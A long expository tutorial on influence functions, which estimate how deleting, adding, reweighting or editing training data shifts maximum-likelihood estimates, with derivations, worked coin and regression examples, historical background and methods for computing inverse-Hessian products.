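# Estimating how altered training data shift maximum-likelihood estimates: influence functions and implicit differentiation

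## Maximum-likelihood fitting and the ways its data can change

Maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard method of fitting a statistical model, picks the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. These values, the maximum-likelihood estimate, change when someone deletes, adds or edits data. Refitting the model on the altered data shows exactly how much they change. Influence functions estimate the result without refitting, using the slopes and curvature of the log-likelihood at the original fit. They are derived by implicit differentiation. For most models, no formula gives the estimate directly in terms of the data, but the estimate satisfies an equation, and differentiating that equation shows how the estimate responds when the data change.

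### The loss and its minimum

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 independent tosses. If p is the chance of heads, the probability of the observed sequence is p⁷(1−p)³. As a function of p, with the data held fixed, this expression is called the likelihood, and it is largest at p = 0.7. Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so we take the negative logarithm, which gives a sum where each head contributes −log p and each tail contributes −log(1−p). Fitting the model means finding the p that minimizes this sum.

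The same steps work for any model with independent observations. Write θ for the parameters, which may be one number or a long list, and ℓ(zᵢ, θ) for minus the log-probability of observation zᵢ. The negative log-likelihood, which serves as the loss, is

L(θ) = ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ).

The loss is a sum with one term per observation, so deleting an observation removes its term. Many machine-learning papers divide this sum by n, which leaves the minimizer unchanged but divides the gradient and Hessian by n. Their formulas therefore need converting to be comparable with formulas for the sum.

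At the bottom of the valley the ground is level. In symbols, the gradient of the loss (the list of its slopes, one for each parameter) is zero at the estimate θ̂:

∇ℓ(z₁, θ̂) + ∇ℓ(z₂, θ̂) + … + ∇ℓ(zₙ, θ̂) = 0.

At the minimum, the slopes of the separate terms cancel, though each is usually nonzero. For the coin at p = 0.7, each head contributes a slope of −1/0.7, about −1.43, and each tail contributes 1/0.3, about 3.33. The seven heads therefore total −10 and the three tails +10. Removing one head leaves a total slope of about +1.43, so the minimum moves to a smaller p. Refitting gives 6/9, or about 0.667.

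How far the estimate moves depends on the curvature of the loss at its minimum. Suppose a second coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. Its loss is also minimized at 0.7, and removing one head leaves the same slope of 1.43 there, but the refitted estimate is 699/999, or 0.6997. It has moved by 0.0003, compared with 0.033 for the first coin. The second derivative of the loss at the minimum is n/(p(1−p)), which is about 48 for the first coin and about 4,760 for the second. When the curvature is larger, the slope changes faster as p moves away from the minimum, so a smaller step cancels the slope left by removing the head.

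With several parameters, the valley can be steep in one direction and shallow in another, so a single number can't describe its curvature. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss at θ̂. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, interpret its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one. A point has more effect if its gradient lies along a direction in which the rest of the data vary little, since moving the estimate that way barely raises the loss on the other points. Statisticians call H the observed information and use its inverse to compute the usual standard errors.

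Much of the literature tests its methods on logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, from a list of features x. The model sets the probability of label y to σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For one observation this gives

- loss: log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx))
- gradient: −σ(−yθᵀx) y x
- contribution to the Hessian: σ(θᵀx) σ(−θᵀx) x xᵀ

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) in the gradient is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so the gradient is almost zero for points the model predicts well and large for points it predicts badly. In the Hessian, the product of the two σ terms reaches its maximum of 1/4 where the model is undecided and approaches zero where the model is confident. Unlike the coin example, logistic regression has no formula for its minimum, so a computer has to search for it step by step, which is one reason refitting takes time.

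The logistic loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Wherever the gradient of a convex loss is zero, the loss is at its minimum, and if the loss is strictly convex, there is at most one such point. Deleting observations from a sum of convex terms leaves a sum of convex terms, so the altered problem is also convex. The method estimates the result of refitting to the altered data, but without convexity, as with neural networks, there may be several possible refits.

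A convex loss may have no minimum. For example, if a flat boundary separates the two labels perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the coefficients grow. The common remedy is to add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, where λ is a positive constant and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty draws the parameters towards zero. It adds λθ to the gradient and λ to the curvature in every direction, so a convex loss becomes strictly convex and its Hessian always has an inverse. The minimum is then a penalised estimate rather than a maximum-likelihood estimate, but the reasoning is unchanged. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each observation's loss, so deleting one of n observations also removes 1/n of the penalty. Keeping the penalty as a separate term avoids this.

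### Deleting, adding, reweighting and editing

There are four things one can do to an observation: delete it, add it, make it count for more or less, or change its contents. A small extension of the loss covers them all. Give each observation a weight:

L(θ, w) = w₁ℓ(z₁, θ) + w₂ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + wₙℓ(zₙ, θ), plus the penalty if there is one.

When every weight is 1, this is the original loss. Deleting an observation changes its weight from 1 to 0. Adding one raises the weight of a candidate already on the list from 0 to 1, and duplicating an existing observation raises its weight from 1 to 2. Reweighting in general can set a weight to any other value. Cross-validation tests a model on blocks of data left out of the fit, and the bootstrap resamples the data so that some points count more than once and others not at all. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues,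 2019) treats both as refits under different weights.

Weights can change continuously, so the estimate can be differentiated with respect to them, which is impossible with a yes-or-no choice to include an observation. As an observation's weight decreases from 1 towards 0, the estimate changes too, and the derivative at 1 gives its initial rate of change. Multiplying this rate by the full change in weight gives the influence estimate. For a deletion, this is roughly the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the deleted point.

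The initial speed can be a poor guide to the effect of deletion, though. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, compares two cases in a linear regression whose complete deletion would shift the fitted values by the same amount. The curvatures he reports imply that slightly reducing a case's weight from its full value moves the fit about twenty times as far for one case as for the other, so extrapolating from the first small step would wrongly rank them far apart. Cook himself was interested in the intermediate weights. In regression, giving a case weight ω means taking its noise variance to be σ²/ω instead of σ². At the extreme, deleting a case means treating it as carrying no information.

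Edits fit into the scheme in two ways. Koh and Liang move weight from the old version of the observation to the new one, which amounts to a deletion plus an addition. This works for edits of any size and for discrete changes, such as a flipped label or a replaced word. If the edit is a small change to a continuous value, such as a measurement or the brightness of a pixel, one can also keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the value itself. Cook's framework allows this too, since the quantities he perturbs can be explanatory variables as well as weights.

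### Why nobody refits for every change

Refitting the model is often a practical way to measure the effect of deleting a single observation. If a model takes one second to fit on 400 observations, trying every single deletion takes less than seven minutes. Trying all 79,800 pairs would take 22 hours, and all 10.6 million or so triples would take four months. For sets of four, *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) gives a figure of 1.05 billion refits, which would take more than 33 years. Yet 400 observations is a small dataset, four of them are only 1% of it, and few models of current interest fit in a second. Additions and edits often have no finite list of cases to try, because the new values can be anything.

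Testing groups one by one is also wasteful because people rarely care about the whole parameter vector. They usually want to know which change to the data would most move some quantity of interest computed from it, such as one coefficient, a prediction or the loss on test data.

A surprising result can depend on very few observations. In data from a microcredit trial in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. An estimate can be this fragile even when its standard error is small, as the coin example shows. The longer record has a standard error one tenth the size, and losing a single head barely changes its estimate. But dropping a tenth of its tosses, all of them heads, lowers the estimate to 600/900, the same 0.667 that the short record gave after losing one toss of ten. More data reduce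 the effect of losing any single observation, but the effect of losing a fixed share of them can be just as large.

Someone who maintains a dataset asks the question in reverse, starting from a model that already behaves badly and asking whether some of the training data are to blame. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists common causes, including measurement error, unrepresentative samples and wrong labels, which occur even in well-known, carefully curated datasets. One bad point can be enough to cause this, as in an example the paper adapts from the robust-statistics literature. The data follow the line y = 2x except for an outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. The least-squares line, which is the maximum-likelihood fit under normally distributed noise, tilts so far towards the outlier that it predicts every training point poorly.

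The bad point may also be there on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to shift the fitted model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker can change only the labels in label flipping, and cannot change them in clean-label poisoning. Some attacks degrade the model for everybody, while targeted attacks change its output on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who can use only a limited number of points needs to know which changes do the most damage, and a defender has to solve the same problem to estimate the worst case.

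### From the jackknife to machine learning

The mathematics predates these security concerns. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memo, starts from the ordinary jackknife, which leaves out each observation in turn and uses the spread of the recomputed estimates to gauge the estimator's variance. Leaving out an observation is the same as giving it zero weight. Jaeckel proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero. One of his examples is an estimate that solves a weighted zero-gradient equation, with maximum likelihood as a special case. He differentiated that equation to get the shift formula for a single parameter. He wanted the formula for estimating variance and bias, rather than for finding suspicious observations.

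Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the same derivative to study robustness. He viewed an estimator as a function that takes a probability distribution and returns a number. The influence curve gives, for each possible value, the rate at which that number changes when a tiny share of data concentrated at that value is mixed into the distribution. It describes how an estimator reacts to contamination in general, whereas an auditor wants to know about the particular observations in one dataset. Cook later complained that for this purpose the curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help", since one has to construct it, choose among several sample versions and decide how to measure its size.

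*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures how far the least-squares estimate moves when one observation is deleted, relative to the confidence region around the original estimate. For least squares, this distance can be computed exactly from the original fit, without running n further regressions. Cook applied the measure to a well-known set of US economic data for 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the estimate furthest, to the edge of a 35% confidence region. The checks in common use would have missed that year, because 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 had the most unusual explanatory variables. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

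Logistic regression lacks that exact shortcut. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that its maximum-likelihood fit is "extremely sensitive" to outlying responses and extreme feature values. His diagnostics approximate each deletion by one step of Newton's method, using quantities the fitting program has already computed. They are still in use. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a manual page for the widely used statistics package SAS, describes plots of them and notes that there are no general cutoffs for a "large" value because the statistics' distributions are generally unknown.

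For decades the method stayed mostly within statistics. Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017, where the closest earlier work they knew of was a 2016 technique for approximating a related quantity in generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. They estimated how a change in the training data shifts the loss on one test example, rather than how it shifts the parameters. They used these estimates to find errors in datasets and to alter training images, too slightly for a person to notice, in ways that flipped a neural network's predictions. They also described two obstacles that had kept others from using the method. Computing second derivatives takes a lot of computation for a large model, and the theory assumes a smooth, convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

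## Deriving the parameter shift from the optimality condition

When the weight of an observation changes slightly, the gradient of the loss at θ̂ is no longer zero, and the minimum moves to where the gradient is zero again. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which the minimum moves and the conditions under which that rate is well defined.

### The implicit function theorem

The circle x² + y² = 1 is a simple example of implicit differentiation. To find how y must change with x to stay on the circle, we can treat y as an unknown function of x and differentiate both sides, without solving for y. This gives 2x + 2y(dy/dx) = 0, so dy/dx = −x/y, which is −0.75 at the point (0.6, 0.8). At (1, 0), the same step would divide by zero. Just to the left of x = 1 the circle has two nearby values of y, and to the right it has none, so no function of x can describe the circle around that point.

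The theorem extends this to any number of equations and unknowns. Suppose we know one solution, and every small movement of the unknowns away from it disturbs the equations in proportion to the size of the movement. Then after a small enough change to the inputs, there is exactly one solution near the old one, and it moves smoothly as the inputs change.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take the exact statement from a textbook. Let F(x, y) be a continuously differentiable function that takes n inputs x and m unknowns y and returns m numbers. Suppose that F(a, b) = 0, and that the m × m matrix of derivatives ∂F/∂y is invertible at (a, b). Then every x close enough to a has exactly one solution y = g(x) close to b. The function g is continuously differentiable, and

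∂g/∂x = −(∂F/∂y)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x.

Once we know g exists, we can prove this formula with the chain rule. F(x, g(x)) is zero for every x near a, so its derivative, ∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂y)(∂g/∂x), is also zero. Solving for ∂g/∂x gives the formula.

In model fitting, the inputs are the weights w, the unknowns are the parameters θ, and F is the gradient of the weighted loss, so ∂F/∂y is the Hessian of that loss. The theorem therefore applies when the loss has two continuous derivatives and its Hessian is invertible at θ̂. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty meets both conditions on any dataset.

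A zero gradient can also mark a maximum or a saddle point. But if the loss curves upwards in every direction at θ̂, it still does so after a small change in the weights, and the point that the theorem tracks remains a minimum. If the loss is strictly convex, this is the only minimum. Otherwise, it is the shifted version of the local minimum that the original fit reached. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a "prevalent misconception" that influence functions work only for convex losses. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the altered estimate as the unique minimizer within a neighbourhood of the original parameters. A refit from scratch may reach a different local minimum, and the formula does not predict which one.

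The derivation does require an invertible Hessian. The function θ⁴ has a single, strict minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is zero. Subtracting a small linear term εθ moves the minimum to the cube root of ε/4, whose derivative with respect to ε is infinite at ε = 0, so the shift cannot be extrapolated linearly from that point.

### Deleting and adding a point

With a penalty, the weighted zero-gradient condition is

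w₁∇ℓ(z₁, θ̂(w)) + … + wₙ∇ℓ(zₙ, θ̂(w)) + λθ̂(w) = 0.

The weight wₖ enters it in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of observation k, and it also affects θ̂(w), on which every term depends. Differentiating with respect to wₖ produces one contribution for each:

- from the multiplier, ∇ℓ(zₖ, θ̂)
- from the movement of the estimate, [w₁∇²ℓ(z₁, θ̂) + … + wₙ∇²ℓ(zₙ, θ̂) + λI] dθ̂/dwₖ

These must sum to zero. When every weight is 1, the matrix in brackets is H. Writing gₖ for ∇ℓ(zₖ, θ̂), we get H dθ̂/dwₖ = −gₖ, and so

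dθ̂/dwₖ = −H⁻¹gₖ.

A deletion changes the weight by −1, and an addition changes it by +1. The influence estimates are therefore

- deleting observation k: shift ≈ H⁻¹gₖ
- adding a new observation z: shift ≈ −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)
- deleting a set T: shift ≈ H⁻¹ times the sum of the gradients of the points in T

The signs make sense because a point's gradient is the direction in which its own loss rises fastest. Including the point in the data keeps the estimate from moving further that way, and deleting it allows that movement. A point being considered for addition has weight 0 in the original fit, so H doesn't include its curvature.

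For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, a head has slope −1.43 and the curvature is 47.6. The influence estimate for deleting a head is −1.43/47.6 = −0.030, and refitting gives −0.033. For adding an eighth head, the influence estimate is +0.030, and refitting moves the parameter from 0.7 to 8/11, a shift of +0.027. A first-order estimate always assigns equal and opposite effects to deleting a point and duplicating it, but in a small sample deletion usually shifts the parameter more.

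Koh and Liang reach the same formula by a Taylor expansion, which makes the approximation easier to see. In the notation used here, adding a small weight ε to a point moves the estimate by some Δ, and the new zero-gradient condition is roughly εg + (H + ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂))Δ = 0. They then keep only terms proportional to ε, which removes ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂) from the bracket. So the influence estimate ignores the curvature that the point itself adds or takes away. (Their own H is an average over n points, and they write deletion as a weight change of −1/n. The two factors of n cancel, leaving the same shift.)

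The estimated shift also depends slightly on how the weights move from the old data to the new. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) keeps the total weight fixed at 1 by multiplying all the weights by 1 − ε, then adding ε to the weight of one observation. The rescaling has no first-order effect because it multiplies a sum of gradients that is already zero, so the derivative is the same. But reaching zero weight now takes ε = −1/(n−1) instead of −1/n, so the estimated shift is n/(n−1) times as large. For the coin this gives −0.0333, which is the exact shift because the estimate is the total share of weight on heads. With thousands of observations the two versions are practically identical.

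Nothing prevents us from differentiating the condition again. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) does this repeatedly, both to refine the estimate and to bound the error of the simpler versions. With a single parameter, the second derivative is

d²θ̂/dwₖ² = −[L‴(dθ̂/dwₖ)² + 2ℓₖ″(dθ̂/dwₖ)] / H,

where L‴ is the third derivative of the whole loss and ℓₖ″ is the second derivative of point k's own loss. The L‴ term appears because the valley isn't a perfect parabola, and the ℓₖ″ term because changing the point's weight also changes the curvature. For the coin they contribute 0.163 and 0.122 to the bracket, so neither is negligible, and the second derivative is −0.006. Adding half of it to each first-order estimate gives −0.033 for the deletion and +0.027 for the addition, both within 0.0004 of the refit.

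### Two ways to edit a point

Suppose an edit replaces z with z′. Moving weight from the old version to the new combines a deletion with an addition, so the estimates add up:

shift ≈ −H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z′, θ̂) − ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)].

The parameter-shift formula requires the gradient only at the original and altered versions of the data point, so it also covers discrete edits such as a flipped label.

The other approach leaves the weight at 1 and differentiates with respect to the contents of the point. Eaton (2024), in *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning*, gives the general rule. If the loss depends on some number t, then

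dθ̂/dt = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂t.

The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂t measures how fast the gradient changes with t while the parameters stay put. Taking t to be a weight gives the deletion formula again. Taking it to be the penalty strength λ gives −H⁻¹θ̂, the rate at which a stronger penalty moves the estimate. For an edit that changes the features x of one observation by a small amount δ, the rule becomes

shift ≈ −H⁻¹[∂²ℓ(z, θ̂)/∂θ∂x]δ,

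where the matrix in brackets has a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. For tiny edits the two approaches agree, because the bracket times δ is then almost exactly the change in the gradient. For larger edits they can differ, and a small regression shows how.

Fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to five points: four copies of (1, 1) and one point at (4, 0). With normally distributed noise of variance 1, each point's loss is ½(y − θx)² plus a constant. Its gradient is θx² − xy, and its second derivative is x². The Hessian is therefore 4 + 16 = 20, and the fitted slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 4/20 = 0.2. Now edit the last point in three different ways:

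| Edit to the last point | Moving weight | Mixed derivative | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| y from 0 to 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| x from 4 to 5 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.062 |
| x from 4 to 4.1 | −0.0081 | −0.0080 | −0.0078 |

The prediction for y is exact because y appears in the gradient only in the term −xy, and not at all in the second derivative. Changing y therefore shifts the gradient by a constant and leaves the parabola's curvature unchanged. Eaton notes that the formula is exact in this case because adding a linear term θᵀv to the quadratic ½θᵀHθ moves its minimum by exactly −H⁻¹v. The prediction would also be exact if y changed to 100, or if all five values of y changed at once.

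Changing x from 4 to 5 also raises the Hessian from 20 to 29, but both formulas still divide by 20. Moving weight gets the change in the gradient right. At the old slope, the point's gradient goes from 3.2 to 5, a difference of 1.8, and dividing that by 29 instead of 20 would give 0.062, the true size of the shift. The mixed derivative also treats x² as linear in x, so it puts the change in the gradient at 1.6. Here that error partly offsets the error from the outdated Hessian, so the mixed derivative comes closer to the true shift. It doesn't always do so. If the last point had started at (4, −2), the same edit to x would change the slope by −0.007, and moving weight (−0.01) would be more accurate than the mixed derivative (−0.02).

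Koh and Liang are right that moving weight works for edits of any size, but only in the sense that the formula is defined for them. Its accuracy depends on how much the edit changes the curvature. A later section deletes the last point altogether, which is a harder test than any edit in the table.

### From the parameters to a quantity of interest

Let φ(θ) be the quantity of interest. By the chain rule, its change when observation k is gone is approximately

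∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹gₖ.

If φ is a single coefficient, ∇φ is a vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, so the formula gives that coefficient's entry in the parameter shift. If φ is the loss on a test point, ∇φ is the gradient of that loss. For an edit, the corresponding shift from the previous section replaces H⁻¹gₖ.

Some quantities depend on the data directly as well as through the parameters. Someone who worries about statistical significance may want to follow the end of a confidence interval, which is the coefficient plus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error changes when observations disappear, even if the coefficient happens to stay put. Broderick and colleagues allow for this by letting φ depend on the weights too, so that

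dφ/dwₖ = ∂φ/∂wₖ − ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ.

To first order, the result doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized. If we describe the coin by its log-odds, θ = log(p/(1−p)), instead of p, the Hessian becomes 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and the gradient of a head becomes −0.3, so deleting a head shifts θ by about −0.143. Multiplying by dp/dθ = 0.21 gives a shift in p of −0.030, as before. Converting the shifted log-odds directly into a probability gives a shift of −0.031, and neither method is reliably more accurate.

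Kreer and colleagues give a statistical reading of the formula. Suppose the parameters vary around θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹, which is roughly the usual measure of their uncertainty. Then, to leading order, ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ is the covariance between φ and the loss of observation k. So if plausible parameter values that fit the observation badly also tend to make φ larger, deleting the observation will raise φ.

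When φ is a test loss, swapping the training point and the test point leaves the expression unchanged, as Eaton points out. Setting them equal gives gₖᵀH⁻¹gₖ, the point's self-influence, which estimates how much the point's loss would rise if it were left out of the training data. Self-influence is never negative at a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Eaton adds the self-influences to the training loss to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each point is predicted by a model fitted to all the others. For the ten coin tosses, the training loss is 6.11 and the self-influences sum to 1, for a total of 7.11. Refitting the model without each toss in turn gives 7.35.

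Koh and Liang used the deletion and editing formulas together to diagnose a faulty model. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the coefficients, because 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. They then estimated each training point's effect on the loss for one misclassified child, and found that the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. Using the mixed-derivative formula, which has a separate entry for each feature, they found that the child indicator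 accounted for a significant part of this influence.

### What the factors mean in logistic regression

Substituting the logistic gradient into the deletion formula gives

shift ≈ −σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) · y · H⁻¹x.

The factor σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) is the size of the residual, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The coin example is a logistic regression with a single feature that always equals 1, and the model assigns tails a probability of 0.3. A head therefore has a residual of size 0.3 and a tail has one of size 0.7, so deleting a tail moves the log-odds more than twice as far as deleting a head (0.333 against 0.143).

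The gradient of the point's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters lies along the vector yx. Multiplying by H⁻¹ rescales this gradient, using a smaller factor in directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves more sharply.

For the loss on a test point, the estimated change after a deletion is

y_test · y · σ(−y_test θ̂ᵀx_test) · σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) · x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

Dropping both residuals and the inverse Hessian would leave only a measure of similarity between the two points, with a sign for whether their labels match. Koh and Liang tested how much the extra factors matter on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the training residual, the formula overstated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are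 never negative and so neither is the similarity between two images. In fact, many of the harmful images shared the test image's label. One was a 7 that, under the model, was so unlike the test 7 that including it in the training data made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

Label flips have a simpler formula still. Before the flip, the gradient is −yx times the probability of the wrong label. Afterwards it is +yx times the probability of what used to be the right one. These probabilities sum to 1, so the difference is exactly yx, and

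shift ≈ −y H⁻¹x.

The estimated shift no longer depends on the residual. By this estimate, flipping a label that the model gave a high probability moves the parameters as far as flipping one that it gave a low probability, if the two points have the same features, although deleting the two points would have very different effects. In the coin example, changing one head to a tail should shift the log-odds by −1/2.1 = −0.476, and refitting gives −0.442. The logistic Hessian doesn't involve the labels, so the flip leaves it unchanged at θ̂, and the error comes entirely from the loss not being quadratic.

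### Fisher information and misspecified models

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ in these formulas is sometimes replaced by the inverse of the Fisher information F. To compute F, the gradient times its transpose is averaged over labels drawn from the fitted model, with the features held at their observed values, and the results are summed over the observations. By a standard identity, F equals the Hessian averaged over the same model-drawn labels. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) use F⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹ for maximum-likelihood models. They show that the two approximately agree when the observed labels follow the fitted distribution, and report that in practice both picked out similar training examples.

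In logistic regression the agreement is exact, even if the model is wrong. Its Hessian contains no labels, so averaging over them changes nothing. Elsewhere there can be a gap. Take a regression y = f(x, θ) plus noise of variance 1, with one parameter and a curved f. Writing f′ and f″ for the derivatives with respect to θ,

- F is the sum of f′²
- H is the sum of f′² − (y − f)f″

If f has the right shape, the residuals y − f scatter around zero, so the extra terms mostly cancel. They may not cancel when f has the wrong shape, and then only H gives the true derivative of the estimate.

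A model is misspecified if no values of its parameters reproduce the distribution that generated the data. Most models in use are misspecified to some degree, but the derivation still applies because it requires only a smooth loss, a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian. These are properties of the loss and the dataset, whatever process produced the data. Broderick and colleagues assume even less, starting from any smooth set of equations that sum to zero over the observations, whether or not they are the gradient of a function. This covers instrumental-variables regression, a method that economists use to estimate causal effects and that need not minimize any particular loss. The formula estimates what the fitting program would return on the altered data, even if that result describes the world poorly.

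Replacing H with the sum of gₖgₖᵀ over the observed data avoids second derivatives, but misspecification makes this shortcut unreliable. If the model is correct, the two matrices are close in large samples, and for the coin they are identical. In the five-point regression, however, the model assumes a noise variance of 1, while every residual has size 0.8. The sum of squared gradients is therefore 12.8, while H is 20, and using the sum would predict that changing the last y from 0 to 1 moves the slope by 0.31 instead of 0.2.

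The usual standard errors fail for the same reason, since H⁻¹ is the covariance of the estimate only if the two matrices agree. The influence estimates themselves supply a replacement. Multiplying each H⁻¹gₖ by its own transpose and adding up the results gives

H⁻¹(g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ)H⁻¹,

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. For independent observations it remains valid in large samples when the model is misspecified, and it is the kind of use Jaeckel had in mind.

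## Computing the inverse-Hessian product

Every influence estimate multiplies a gradient by H⁻¹. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, so the best way to compute this product depends mainly on p.

### Small models

With up to a few thousand parameters, the simplest method is to form H and factorize it. If H is positive definite, the Cholesky factorization writes it as RRᵀ, where R is lower triangular. Solving two triangular systems by substitution then gives H⁻¹g without computing the inverse. Forming H takes about np² operations for n observations, and factorizing it takes about p³/3. Each solve after that takes only about 2p², so computing the shift for every observation is fast.

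For the hospital model in the previous section, with 20,000 patients and 127 features, forming H takes about 320 million operations and factorizing it takes less than a million. A laptop does both in under a second. With a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries, which fill 8 terabytes in double precision, and factorizing it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

### One solve for each quantity of interest

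In the formula ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ, only gₖ changes from one training point to the next. Since H is symmetric, we can solve Hs = ∇φ once and then estimate the effect of deleting any observation as sᵀgₖ. A search through a million training points takes one solve and a million dot products, instead of a million solves. To estimate how one deletion affects many predictions, it takes less computation to solve for H⁻¹gₖ once and multiply the result by each ∇φ. Self-influence needs a separate solve for every point because both vectors change with the point.

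The training gradients can require more resources than the solve. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the most influential points involves a backward pass over the entire training set. Someone who expects many queries can store the gradients instead of recomputing them, but *LoRIF* (2026) describes both options as a bottleneck for large datasets, separate from the curvature.

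### Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradients

Solvers for larger models never form H. They work with products Hv for chosen vectors v. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty,

Hv = Σᵢ σ(θ̂ᵀxᵢ) σ(−θ̂ᵀxᵢ) (xᵢᵀv) xᵢ + λv.

Each xᵢᵀv is a single number, so the whole product takes a multiple of np operations rather than np². For other models, automatic differentiation gives the exact product in about the time of a gradient. One can also approximate it by subtracting two gradients:

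Hv ≈ [∇L(θ̂ + εv) − ∇L(θ̂ − εv)] / 2ε.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied this second formula, which requires two gradient evaluations per product, to language models with more than 100 billion parameters. If ε is too large, the formula averages the curvature over too long an interval, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. For a vector v of length 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, they put the best ε between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², with errors of around 10⁻⁵. The 16-bit format common in training large models raises the error to about 10⁻².

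The conjugate gradient method uses these products to solve Hs = v. It minimizes ½sᵀHs − vᵀs, which has gradient Hs − v and is therefore lowest at the solution. Starting from s = 0, it moves along v to the lowest point in that direction. It then chooses each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo the earlier minimizations. In exact arithmetic this reaches the solution in at most p steps, and far fewer are often enough for a good approximation.

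The number of steps conjugate gradients takes depends on the eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures along perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. If H has only two distinct eigenvalues, say 100 and 1, the method finishes in two steps, however many parameters there are. It takes more steps when the eigenvalues are widely scattered.

Each step needs a product over the whole dataset, because the method works poorly with the noise from small batches. The method also assumes that H has no negative eigenvalues, which is often false for neural networks. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes an attempt to use it on the raw Hessian of a model that handles both images and text. The largest influence estimate changed as the number of iterations went from 10 to 40 to 160, so the result depended on when the solver stopped. One safeguard, which takes only one more product, is to multiply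 the final s by H and compare the result with v.

### The stochastic series

For large datasets, Koh and Liang turned to a method that looks at only a few observations per step. It rests on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which converges for a between 0 and 2. The matrix version is

H⁻¹ = α[I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …],

where α is a small positive step size. To sum the series against a vector v, start from u₀ = v and repeat

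uₜ = v + (I − αH̃ₜ)uₜ₋₁.

Here H̃ₜ estimates H by summing the Hessians of a random batch of b observations and multiplying the sum by n/b. On average, αuₜ approaches H⁻¹v. Machine-learning papers usually call this recursion LiSSA, short for "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm".

The largest eigenvalue limits the step size α. Each step multiplies the average error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − αμ, so the average error shrinks in every direction if α is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and α = 0.009, the average error shrinks tenfold per step in the first direction but only 0.9% per step in the second, where it takes about 510 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. Raising α to 0.03 to speed this up would double the error in the first direction at each step.

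Individual runs may not converge even if their average does. For example, a model might have 100 parameters, with each observation carrying information about just one of them. If the loss is averaged over the n observations and its curvature is 1 in every direction, each observation has curvature 100 in its own direction and none in the others. With α = 0.5 and one observation per step, the average error halves each time. But 1% of the time the step multiplies the error in a given direction by −49, so the expected squared error grows 25-fold per step. With batches of 200, each step multiplies the existing squared error by about 0.37 on average, and the recursion stabilizes.

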